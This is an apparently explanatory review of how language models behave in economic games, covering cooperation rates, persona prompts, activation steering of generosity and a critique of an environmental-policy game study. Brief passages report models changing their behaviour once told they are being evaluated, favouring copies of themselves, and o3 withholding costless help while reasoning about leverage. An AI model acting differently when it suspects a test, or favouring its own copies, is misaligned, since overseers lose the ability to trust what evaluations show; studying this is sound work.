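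A larger test found that reasoning did not consistently reduce cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds, with no system prompt. The ten cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time with reasoning off and 39.3% with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5% with reasoning on. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its ordinary one, 36.6% against 31.0%. All three reasoning versions did better in games that reward thinking several steps ahead, so reasoning did affect how they played.

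These results don't refute Li and Shirado's, because most of Affonso's games are repeated. Attention to payoffs lowers cooperation in a one-shot dilemma but could help sustain it in repeated games.

Recent models differed widely in Affonso's other results. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. In the opening round, the closest thing to a one-shot choice, the four larger Claude models cooperated every time, Gemini 3 Pro 87% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%. Affonso attributes the spread mainly to each company's training. Reasoning doesn't explain it, because GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro both reason by default, although Affonso lists them as standard models. Some of the gap between large and small models may instead come from their opponents, since the larger models played only against fixed strategies while the smaller ones also played each other.

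Some of the older models' apparent kindness was probably confusion. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. Three recent reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated every time. The older, non-reasoning models did not, even though cooperating was better for both players. If a model can't reliably find the better action in a game without a conflict of interest, its cooperation in a dilemma is weak evidence that it is willing to sacrifice its own payoff.

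Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, searched the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B for patterns that distinguish generous dictators from selfish ones. The patterns that promote words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly also active in multi-step reasoning tasks, while those that promote "zero" and "minimal" were also active in quick judgements. This is roughly the reverse of spontaneous giving and calculated greed, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

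Models also sometimes withhold help when the payoffs give them no reason to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another at no cost to themselves, but OpenAI's o3 still held back. Its reasoning included terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, although the task involved no market. This looks more like playing a negotiator, a role nobody had assigned, than following the payoffs.

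### The assistant as a hidden baseline

A model without an assigned persona still has a character, because post-training also shapes its responses to prompts that describe a game. Mei and colleagues imply this when they write that occupational personas alter the chatbots' "default role as a helpful assistant". A persona experiment therefore compares an assigned role with the one the developer has already given the model.

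With no persona, a model can play the dictator game much as it does when told it is generous. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a Llama model gave away 46.4% of the money with no persona, 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous, and 22.1% when described as selfish. A researcher who tried only the generous persona might conclude that personas hardly matter. Generosity without a persona also varies by game. As the investor in a trust game, where money grows on its way to a partner who may return some of it, the same model sent only 16.4% with no persona.

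Training also prepares an assistant to justify itself to an audience, which may raise the baseline. GPT-3.5 gave more as a dictator when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its choice or told it the game's host was watching. Many experiments routinely include a request for an explanation, and the free-text format that Einwiller and colleagues used encourages one.

Different teams therefore find very different baselines for the same model. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), where models answered without reasoning. It contributed 94% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's. Harsher opponents can't explain the low figure, because the model cooperated only 14% of the time even when its partner had just done so. The wording of the prompts may explain some of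 the difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompt refers to contributing to a project, which may have cued the model to cooperate, while Affonso's labels the options with arbitrary letters in random order.

Ordinary models give about half in the dictator game. This finding has survived rewording best, holding across ten wordings and in most of the eight models tested. Differences between particular models can survive too. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story and changed its parameters, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected. Exact cooperation rates are much less robust to such changes. Li and Shirado's reasoning effect has appeared in several games and model families, but they used only one wording for each game. Because relying on a single baseline could create or hide a persona effect, studies should compare personas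 with several neutral wordings and system prompts.

Newer models remain sensitive to a few added sentences. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) told three models that they were AI instances earning credits to pay for their own running costs, and let them choose how many credits they and another model would receive. Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly every partner's credits as equal in value to its own. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only if the prompt described the partner as a copy of itself or as having similar goals. Perrault and Wilder then told the models that this was an evaluation, which would run many times and score models by their average credits. GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 became much less willing to give up credits, while Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies over other models.

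The added text announces a test but also names a goal, which makes it partly a preference persona, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the announcement. Models can also suspect a test without an announcement. GLM 5.3 raised the possibility of a test or simulation in its reasoning or stated rationale in 19% of the ordinary trials, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1 and almost none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Perrault and Wilder treat these rates as minimums, because GLM 5.3 mentioned an evaluation only 46% of the time even when the prompt said outright that it was one.

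## What changes when a model is told to be selfish, fair or generous?

Telling a model to be selfish, fair or generous usually shifts its choices in that direction, sometimes in nearly every trial. Giving it an age, gender, occupation or personality type has less reliable effects, which can go in opposite directions in different models. Researchers have also begun to change how much a model gives without changing the prompt, by editing the numbers the model computes as it processes the text.

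### Three personas in six dictator games

Horton and colleagues tested their three preference personas (own payoff, total payoff and fairness) in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek played each game 100 times under each persona, and again without one. The dictator has only two options, so it is easy to check whether a choice fits the persona.

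In the game Barc2, the dictator chooses between Left, which gives each player 400 points, and Right, which gives the dictator 375 and the other player 750. Choosing Right means giving up 25 points so that the other player gets 350 more. A dictator who cares only about their own payoff picks Left because 400 is more than 375, and one who cares only about fairness also picks Left because the gap between the players is zero rather than 375. A dictator who cares only about the total picks Right, which yields 1,125 points rather than 800. Charness and Rabin's human subjects split almost evenly between the two options.

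The table applies the same arithmetic to all six games, with the dictator's payoff first in each pair.

| Game | Left | Right | Own payoff | Total payoff | Fairness | People choosing Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 375, 750 | Left | Right | Left | 52% |
| Barc8 | 600, 300 | 500, 700 | Left | Right | Right | 67% |
| Berk15 | 700, 200 | 600, 600 | Left | Right | Right | 27% |
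| Berk23 | 200, 800 | 0, 0 | Left | Left | Right | 100% |
| Berk26 | 800, 0 | 400, 400 | Left | tie | Right | 78% |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 400, 750 | tie | Right | Left | 31% |

(For Berk29, Horton and colleagues use a human figure of 68%. Charness and Rabin reported 31%, so the 2026 paper may have used the share who chose Right by mistake.)

With a persona, all four models made choices that almost exactly matched the predictions in the table. The own-payoff result is the least impressive, because a model that always answered Left would also pass. It would fail four of the six games under each of the fairness and total-payoff personas. To pass all three tests, a model has to add or subtract the payoffs in each game and apply the right rule to the result.

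The clearest exceptions came in Berk23, where the dictator can either accept 200 points while the other player gets 800, or leave both with nothing, which closes the gap but destroys 1,000 points. None of Charness and Rabin's subjects chose to leave both with nothing, and Horton and colleagues call the game spiteful. Under the fairness persona, DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not choose the equal outcome. This counts as a failure only if "fairness" means the smallest possible gap. Few people would say that fairness requires taking 800 points from someone for no one's benefit, so the two models' choices may fit the ordinary meaning of the word better than the equal outcome does.

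In Berk26 both options total 800, so the total-payoff persona doesn't favor either one. Yet GPT-4o always chose the equal split under this persona. It seems to return to its habit of dividing money equally when the instruction gives no guidance.

Without a persona, none of the models chose much like the human subjects. Llama-3-70B looked more selfish than the other three, which tended to favour the larger total payoff. The personas largely removed these differences, so one sentence of instruction affected the models' choices more than the differences in the four companies' training did. The personas also removed most of the variety in the answers. People split 52 to 48 in the Barc2 game, while a model with a preference persona gives nearly the same answer every time.

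### The default limits the effect

How much a preference persona changes a model's choices depends on what the model chooses without one. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave away nearly half even without a persona, and it seems to treat half as the generous answer. That would explain why "generous" hardly changed its giving, while "selfish" changed it a great deal.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found the reverse in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. They wrote five prompt openings that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest, and collected 50 responses to each in six games, including the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the proposer's role in the ultimatum game. The altruistic openings made the responses more generous. The self-interested ones hardly changed them, probably because the model gave away only $15 of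 $100 as dictator even without an opening.

A model's choices without a persona can also differ between studies. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-7B gave away more than people did in their version of the dictator game. They used the variant that Alibaba had post-trained to follow instructions, and Sun and Zhang may not have. That could explain why the results differ, but so could differences in the prompts.

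### Identities in the ultimatum and public-goods games

Identity personas leave more for the model to infer. Wang and colleagues tested 14 of them, covering gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, with prompts such as "I want you to act as a male decision maker". GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B acted as dictator, as proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, and as contributor to a public good. They also played a single-player risk game. For each combination, the researchers collected 100 valid answers and checked whether the average differed significantly from the same model's average without a persona.

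The persona significantly changed the model's decision in 35.7% of the 280 tests. Responders' decisions in the ultimatum game changed most often (29 of 56 tests), and contributions to the public good changed least often (7 of 56). Occupations changed the decision more often (48.3% of tests) than demographic traits did (26.3%).

These percentages show how often a persona had a detectable effect, not how large the effect was. The distinction matters most for the responder. Without a persona, GPT-4o accepted an offer of $1 in all 100 trials. Because that baseline has no variation, a persona that consistently raised the minimum accepted offer to $2 would count as a significant change, though it would hardly alter the game. A lack of variation also makes the public-goods result more informative. DeepSeek always contributed exactly half without a persona, so even a small shift should have been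 easy to detect, yet few shifts appeared across the four models.

The length of the occupation prompts may also explain part of their advantage. They included a list of the job's main tasks, while the demographic prompts were only a few words long. The format of the question mattered at least as much as the identity. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with 21 numbered options, 11 of 20 decisions changed significantly.

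An identity persona can change which preferences a model's choices imply without making those choices less consistent. In a separate experiment, the models made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, or between themselves and another player, at exchange rates that varied from round to round. Economists can score such a series for consistency by checking whether any stable set of preferences could have produced all 25 choices. None of the personas changed the score in any of 112 tests. Putting all 25 questions into a single prompt did change it, lowering Llama's score on the decisions involving another player from 0.97 to 0.76, out of a maximum of 1.

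Information about the other player can work against a model's assigned preference. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) gave models either a "collective" or a "selfish" prompt in a repeated public-goods game and told some of them that they were playing against themselves. In three of the four models, being told this generally led to more free-riding under the collective prompt and more cooperation under the selfish one.

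### Personality types and demographic profiles

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested much more detailed identities in the dictator game. Each trial combined a random age, gender, race, education, income, marital status and occupation with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The models were GPT-4o and open Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models of various sizes. Ma also varied the situation, for example by telling the dictator that the recipient was a friend, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. Ma then ran a regression for each model to estimate how much each trait changed the share given.

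The same trait often had opposite effects in different models. Higher household income increased giving in the Gemma and Llama models but reduced it in Phi and Qwen. Gemma2-27B and Llama-3.1-405B gave more when the persona was extraverted or a "feeling" type, as Ma expected from research on people. Llama-3.1-70B gave more when the persona was introverted, and GPT-4o did not respond detectably to personality. Across 14 persona and situational factors, Llama-3.1-405B matched the direction found in human studies on ten and GPT-4o on only two.

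Ma suggests that larger models such as GPT-4o may have learned to ignore such traits through developers' efforts to remove stereotypes. That would be an improvement for a model that advises people or acts for them, but it makes the model less useful as a simulated population. Each response also had to state the players' final payoffs, which the weaker models often got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B was right in only 5% of trials, compared with 96% for Llama-3.1-70B. Ma analysed only the correct trials, so the estimates for the weakest models are based on a small and unusual subset of their answers.

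The situation affected the models' choices more consistently than the assigned identity did. Eight of ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and most gave less when the rules also allowed them to take money from the other player. This makes more sense if the models respond to whatever in the prompt bears most directly on the decision than if they act as the assigned person. Meeting someone later is a more obvious reason to be generous than being 43 and married.

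Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough comparison between giving a model a preference and giving it an identity. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the single word "selfish" roughly halved the model's giving. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, gave the same model a gender and an age. The odds of giving anything were 1.24 times as high with a female persona as with a male one, a difference that could be due to chance, and age had no detectable effect. The prospect of meeting the recipient later multiplied the odds by 2.26. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so their exact figures aren't comparable, but the gap between the effects of "selfish" and of gender or age is wide. Explicit preferences change choices most and most predictably. Occupations have some effect, while gender, age and personality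 type have effects that researchers can't safely predict for a new model.

The training data may explain part of this weakness. Writers rarely state their own age or ethnicity, so most text that mentions these traits is by someone describing other people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model assigned a group's identity tends to resemble an outsider's description of the group more than the group itself. They also cite evidence that "male" and "female" personas can shift a model's answers in the same direction relative to no persona. If so, part of the shift comes from having any persona at all, and a researcher who compares only the male persona with no persona would mistake that part for an effect of gender.

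### Finding the difference inside the model

To find out how a single word changes the choice, Zhang and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. The model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each of its 32 layers revises in turn. Meta, the developer, has released the model's parameters, so researchers can record the activations and edit them while the model is running.

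The two prompts were identical except that one began "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker". At each layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and subtracted those for the selfish prompt from those for the generous one. The result is a direction in the space of the model's activations that leads from "selfish" to "generous".

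That direction mixes many things together. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as sadness or the middle of a range. The researchers used a dot product to score each feature by how strongly the difference between the two prompts' activations pointed along the feature's direction. They repeated this with eight variants of the prompts, which, for example, changed the amount of money to $20, $70 or $128, or replaced "selfish" with "egoistic". They kept only features that stood out in all nine pairs and always pointed the same way. They selected the top 2,048 from more than eight million features, and most of those selected were in the middle layers.

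This is only a correlation so far, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether the features affect giving. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the selected features' values with those from the selfish run, then did the reverse. Each time, giving moved strongly towards the other condition. Most of the effect came from 328 features that are mainly active in tasks with several steps of reasoning. Setting just these to their selfish values cut giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two personas. Doing the same with a similar number of features linked to quick judgements cut giving by 1.0 points, and with a random selection of other candidate features by 0.6. The small effect of the random selection shows that disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the larger drop.

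Patching features that promote emotional words had little effect. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless speculate that the representations may have more to do with avoiding guilt than with the pleasure of giving, because negative-emotion features outnumbered positive ones by about nine to one. The patching result counts against this, and many features may promote gloomy words in response to "selfish" only because it is an unpleasant word.

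A more serious doubt is what the influential features represent. The researchers labelled a feature "self-interested" if it promotes words such as "zero", "keep" or "small", and "fairness" if it promotes words such as "half", "equal" or "50". They also took their measurements just before the model produces the number. Some of these features may therefore represent only the answer the model is about to give, in which case patching them would change the choice without affecting whatever led to it. The variants with other sums of money reduce this worry, since half of $128 isn't 50, but a feature for "about half of whatever is on offer" would still pass the screening.

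### Changing the choice without a persona

Patching needs a matching pair of prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the feature differences into a steering vector **f**, which they could add to the activations **h** under a neutral prompt:

**h**′ = **h** + α**f**.

A positive α pushes the model towards generosity and a negative α towards selfishness. As α rose, giving in the dictator game rose steadily from near zero towards an equal split. The same vector, unchanged, also worked in games it wasn't derived from. As the investor in a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Contributions to the public good and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with positive α and fell with negative α.

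The best clue to what the vector does comes from the responder's role in the ultimatum game, where positive steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A responder who cared more about the other player should accept smaller offers, since a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. Demanding more fits a norm of equal division, or a tendency to name larger shares whatever the number represents, and neither is "altruism", the word in the paper's title.

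To rule out a general effect on numbers, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three short puzzles with numerical answers, such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The answers barely changed. This is some evidence against a general effect, but it isn't decisive, because the puzzles have right answers, unlike choices about sharing, and those answers may be harder to shift. They also tried the vector on investment and saving decisions, which have no right answer and no second player. But they treated these as further tests of transfer rather than as checks for a general effect, because generosity may be related to risk-taking and patience in people.

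Sun and Zhang built their vector from different material, which makes it less likely that the vector only represents the answer the model is about to give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about things like charity and helping colleagues, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered them with altruistic and non-altruistic prompt openings. A second model rated the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs with a clear contrast. They averaged the activations over each whole response and took the difference between the altruistic and non-altruistic averages. The procedure didn't involve splitting $100, but adding three times the vector at layer 20 raised average giving in the dictator game from $15 to $55. Because this is more than half, it can't come from a rule of equal division.

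Subtracting the vector made Qwen slightly more self-interested at strengths up to two, but at higher strengths its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games went up. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Strong steering in either direction also damaged the responses, which became repetitive or grandiose and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

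The stated reasons changed along with the choices. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response when the researchers subtracted three times the vector, and almost never when they added it. The pattern was reversed for the word "kind". But the reasons and choices did not always change by the same amount, or even in the same direction. In a game where the model has cost another player $100 and can pay compensation, the strongest positive steering tripled the altruism rating that a second model gave the responses, but raised the amount paid by only half. A "forgiveness" vector built in the same way made Qwen sound more forgiving after a betrayal in a trust game, but Qwen sent less money, typically explaining that a cautious $30 would help to rebuild confidence.

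Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expectations about others, using scenarios in which someone else decides how much to give. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism vector did. In the ultimatum game, a proposer's offer can reflect either kindness or fear of rejection, and separate vectors could in principle let a researcher raise one without the other.

It is less clear whether steering beats a good prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.3-70B across four tasks, including the responder's role in the ultimatum game. Both sparse-autoencoder features and a simpler kind of steering vector generally gave more control than a basic persona prompt, but the advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to reason first. The paper uses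 the ultimatum responder to measure altruism, which is awkward because a purely selfish responder would also accept a low offer.

### An attempt to steer gender

Ma tried to change how much a demographic trait affects giving, which is harder than changing generosity because generosity is closer to the decision itself. In a $20 game, he randomly varied the persona's age and gender, the framing and the prospect of a later meeting. He averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over all trials with a female persona, subtracted the average for male personas, and removed the parts that overlapped with the other variables. He then kept only the component along the model's "decision direction", the difference in activations between trials in which it gave $10 and trials in which it gave nothing. He added multiples of this component, from −30 to 30, at each of 31 layers.

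Ma tested 1,891 interventions, each with 1,000 trials. The female persona had a statistically significant effect on giving in 320 of them, or 17%. In 315 of those 320, it increased giving, even where Ma had pushed the model away from "female". The correlation between the strength of the push and the size of the effect was below 0.05. These results are much weaker than the abstract's claim that manipulating such vectors can "substantially alter" how the variables relate to the model's decisions.

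These results look much like 1,891 repetitions of the original experiment. Before any steering, the female persona had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. If that effect was real and the interventions did nothing, about a fifth of the repetitions would still reach significance by chance, nearly all of them in the positive direction. The number of usable answers per 1,000 also varied across interventions about as much as chance alone would produce (a standard deviation of 15.3, compared with an expected value of about 15.4). Ma acknowledges that the interventions show no clear pattern and suggests complex interactions inside the model. A simpler explanation is that gender barely affects this model's giving, so the component he extracted was tiny and remained too weak even when multiplied by 30.

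The failure fits the behavioural results. The gender vector came from a persona that hardly changes how much the model gives, unlike the prompts used to derive the generosity vectors, which change it a great deal.

### Causes and motives

In the successful interventions, Zhang and colleagues kept every word of the prompt fixed and changed a small set of internal features, and giving fell. Those features must therefore be among the causes of the drop, which comparing prompts could not have established. Since the same vector works in several games, the model seems to use partly the same mechanism in each, rather than a separate one for every experiment.

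But the interventions show only that the features can change giving, not that they produce the model's ordinary giving. The researchers found the features by contrasting two personas, so the vector may represent something like "the instructions say to be generous". Adding it under a neutral prompt would then be another way of assigning a persona. To test whether the model's default giving depends on these features, a researcher would have to switch them off under a neutral prompt, without pushing them towards the selfish values, and see whether the model stops giving.

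Several motives could lead a dictator to choose the same split. Changing the price of giving can distinguish them. Suppose the dictator has $100, and the recipient gets either $4 or 25 cents for every dollar the dictator gives.

| What the dictator aims for | Gives if each dollar becomes $4 | Gives if each dollar becomes $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | $100 | $0 |
| Equal final payoffs | $20 | $80 |
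| Handing over half | $50 | $50 |
| Own payoff only | $0 | $0 |

In the ordinary dictator game, equalizing final payoffs and handing over half both lead to a gift of $50, while maximizing the total payoff gives no guidance. Zhang and colleagues ran both of these modified games, and steering moved giving in the expected direction in each. An increase in giving when each dollar becomes 25 cents is evidence against the aim of maximizing the total, which would mean giving nothing. But either of the other two aims could increase giving from a low starting point in either game. Telling them apart would require knowing the amount at which giving settles and whether it changes with how much the recipient gets per dollar, both under steering and under the plain instruction to be generous.

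## What do models do when the role and the payoffs point in different directions?

To test whether a model follows its role or its payoffs, researchers need a player whose role suggests one action and whose payoffs favour another. An experiment from early 2026 tried to create this conflict in a game about environmental policy. The persona prompts changed the models' choices, but the data don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that role-based personas keep models from following their payoffs, even when the models can see them all.

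### Four players and sixteen outcomes

The game has four players, and each chooses between two actions. The last column summarises what the persona prompt adds to the player's title.

| Player | Greener action | Alternative | Content of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Produce cleanly | Pollute | Prefers profit and flexibility, but scandals could bring harsh regulation |
| Government | Regulate | Don't regulate | Regulation pleases the public and angers industry, while inaction risks crises |
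| Environmental Activist | Campaign | Save resources | Wants ambitious climate action, and silence could cost the movement momentum |
| Citizen Coalition | Buy green | Buy cheap | Green products cost more now but make communities cleaner later |

Each of the four players chooses between two actions, so there are sixteen possible outcomes. The researchers were interested in two of them: the "Green Transition", in which everyone takes the greener action, and the "Tragedy of the Commons", in which nobody does.

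Each of the 53 scenarios has its own description and payoffs. In 41 of them, the Green Transition is the Nash equilibrium. In one, for example, a global carbon tax of $200 a ton makes clean production four times as profitable as polluting. In the other 12, the tragedy is the equilibrium. In one of these, a trade embargo blocks the parts that clean factories need, so polluting is the only way to produce anything.

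The researchers give an example of the Industrialist's payoffs. The other three players can combine their actions in eight ways, so each of the Industrialist's two actions has eight possible payoffs. Polluting earns at least 9.5 points in every case, while clean production earns at most 3.0, so polluting is dominant by at least 6.5 points.

The Industrialist faces little conflict between role and payoffs because its persona also favours profit. The conflict is sharpest for the Activist, whose role is to campaign but whose payoffs in a tragedy scenario favour saving resources.

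The players had either their personas or a neutral prompt, and the payoffs were either shown in a table of all sixteen outcomes or hidden, so that the model had to infer them from the scenario. The experiment ran all four combinations on four open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. All are small by the standards of 2026, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. In each game, the same model played all four parts in separate prompts. Each scenario ran five times per combination, so each model played 60 games in tragedy scenarios and 205 in green ones under each combination.

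### The results in tragedy and green scenarios

This table shows how often the four players' choices formed an equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | Neutral prompt, payoffs hidden | Neutral prompt, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65% |
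| Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Only the two Qwen models regularly reached an equilibrium, and only when the payoffs were visible and they had no persona. The paper's headline figure, a shift of "up to 90 percentage points", comes from Qwen-32B's rise from 0% to 90%.

Only eight of the 16 experiments used personas, and seven of those eight had a rate of 0%. The paper also reports that 12 of 16 experiments had a rate of 0% when players had personas, but five of those 12 used the neutral prompt. Removing the persona made no difference for Llama and Mistral, so the persona can't be what kept them from the equilibrium. They may have been unable to find it in a table with 16 rows. The paper is inconsistent about whether that table listed everyone's payoffs or only the player's own. A player who sees only their own payoffs can spot a dominant action but can't work out what the others will do.

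The persona had the opposite effect in the green scenarios, where equilibrium was more common with it.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | Neutral prompt, payoffs hidden | Neutral prompt, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |

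Role and payoffs mostly agree in these scenarios, so a model that followed either should do well. Qwen-32B did badly with visible payoffs and the neutral prompt, the condition in which it had seemed to follow its payoffs. It reached 88 equilibria in that condition, but only 10 were Green Transitions, so it reached the Green Transition in at most 5% of the 205 games where that was the equilibrium.

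This undermines the 90% figure as evidence that Qwen-32B follows payoffs. A model that follows payoffs should change its choice when they switch, and Qwen-32B hardly did. When the prompt asked for an equilibrium, the model may have repeated the textbook answer that everyone defects. Qwen-7B responded to the payoffs somewhat better, at 65% and 53%.

### What else changed with the persona

The neutral prompt told the model that it was "a player in a strategic game" and asked it to choose on the basis of the payoffs. It also described both actions as best responses to what the others were expected to do, with the words "Nash equilibrium" in brackets. This in effect assigned the model the role of a game theorist, whereas a true no-persona condition contains only the rules of the game.

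Qwen-32B's jump to 90% could therefore come from removing the identity, adding an instruction to find an equilibrium, or both. The researchers write that players with visible payoffs also had to identify an equilibrium, apparently with or without personas. If so, the role-players received a similar instruction and still didn't reach the tragedy, which supports the researchers' case. But they had to combine that instruction with a role, while the neutral players had no other guidance. To isolate the effect of identity, the experiment would need to use the same instruction in every condition and add or remove only the sentences about the role.

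When payoffs are hidden, the neutral prompt also has the problem that it tells the model to use "the payoff information provided" but provides none. It isn't surprising that both Qwen models needed the payoff table.

The personas also include more than identities. The Activist prompt includes a claim about consequences, that silence could make the movement lose momentum, and the Industrialist prompt includes an explicit preference for profit. Both are therefore partly preference personas, which models tend to obey.

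When the role and the payoffs conflict, a model's choice is hard to interpret, and better prompts wouldn't entirely solve the problem. In game theory, a player's payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about, so a climate activist's payoff should already include the benefit of a successful campaign. A prompt that combines "you want ambitious climate action" with a higher payoff for staying silent therefore describes what the player wants in two conflicting ways. A model that campaigns may be ignoring its incentives, or it may be treating the points as incomplete because they leave out what matters most to an activist.

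The wording of the actions could also affect what models choose. The Industrialist can "maximize profit via lax pollution controls" or invest in clean production. A model could avoid the first option because it sounds irresponsible, whatever its role. Models did lean somewhat towards the greener actions without personas. With the neutral prompt and hidden payoffs, 15% to 27% of games in the tragedy scenarios still ended in a Green Transition.

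### One campaigner is enough

The equilibrium rate is a poor measure of how often a model follows its payoffs, because the tragedy requires all four players to take the alternative action. Suppose the Industrialist pollutes, the Government doesn't regulate and the citizens buy cheap products, but the Activist campaigns. Three players have followed their payoffs and one its role, so the game doesn't count as an equilibrium. If all 60 games went this way, the equilibrium rate would be 0% even though 75% of the choices followed the payoffs.

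Even if each of the four players independently chose the higher-paying action 80% of the time, all four would do so in only 41% of games (0.8⁴).

Rates of the fully green outcome give a better idea of what the players did. An appendix table lists them for the tragedy scenarios.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Neutral prompt, payoffs hidden | Payoffs visible, with or without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
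| Llama-8B | 45.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 28.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Qwen-32B | 31.7% | 15.0% | 0% |

When the payoffs were hidden, the personas made green outcomes 10 to 37 percentage points more common, and the effect had the same direction in all four models. This is the experiment's best evidence that roles matter. Some of these choices are hard to justify except by the role, since one scenario states that green products aren't available.

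The last column suggests the opposite. When the researchers showed the payoffs to players with personas, the fully green outcome disappeared. The tragedy equilibrium didn't appear either, so each game must have ended in a mixture of greener and less green actions. The Industrialist is the player most likely to have chosen a less green action, because its role and payoffs both favour polluting. Whichever player it was, the incentives (or the added instruction to find an equilibrium) influenced models that still had their personas. The equilibrium rate doesn't show this change because it was at or near zero both before and after.

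The tables are also inconsistent with one another, so their exact figures are unreliable. For the Qwen models with personas and hidden payoffs, another table allows at most 2 and 4 green outcomes in the tragedy scenarios, while this one lists 19 and 17. The appendix records no tragedy outcomes in any condition, not even for Qwen-32B with the neutral prompt and visible payoffs, where 54 of 60 games ended in equilibrium.

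Qwen-7B's 65% has a similar problem. With visible payoffs and the neutral prompt, the model reached 147 equilibria, and the paper classifies 132 of them as Green Transitions. Only 108 of the 147 came from green scenarios, so at least 24 of the 39 from tragedy scenarios must have been Green Transitions too. That leaves at most 15 tragedies in 60 games, or 25%. The researchers may have mislabelled some outcomes. Until they explain the discrepancy, 65% and 90% are best read as rates of reaching some equilibrium rather than rates of reaching the tragedy.

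The sample is also effectively smaller than 60 games per condition, because each condition has only 12 scenarios, played five times at a low temperature that makes repeated answers similar. The significance tests treat the games as independent, which hardly matters for a difference between 0% and 90% but matters more for the smaller differences. With only 12 scenarios, a few unusual ones could also have a large influence on the results.

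The researchers also looked for the mechanism in the models' explanations. With the neutral prompt and visible payoffs, 99.7% of Qwen-32B's explanations contained game-theoretic terms, and "strategic" appeared 368 times. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from identity-driven to payoff-driven reasoning. But the neutral prompt itself contains the words "strategic", "best response" and "Nash equilibrium", so the model may have been partly echoing the prompt. The required answer format also puts the action before the explanation, so the word counts describe how the model justified a choice it had already made.

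### Varying the game and the setting separately

The earlier paper *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) used a better design for separating the two influences. It combined each of four games with each of five social settings. All four games use the same four payoff values, and a player chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect).

| Game | Both play C | C against D | D against C | Both play D | Best choice for own points |
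|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Always D |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | The opposite of the other player |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | The same as the other player |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Always C |

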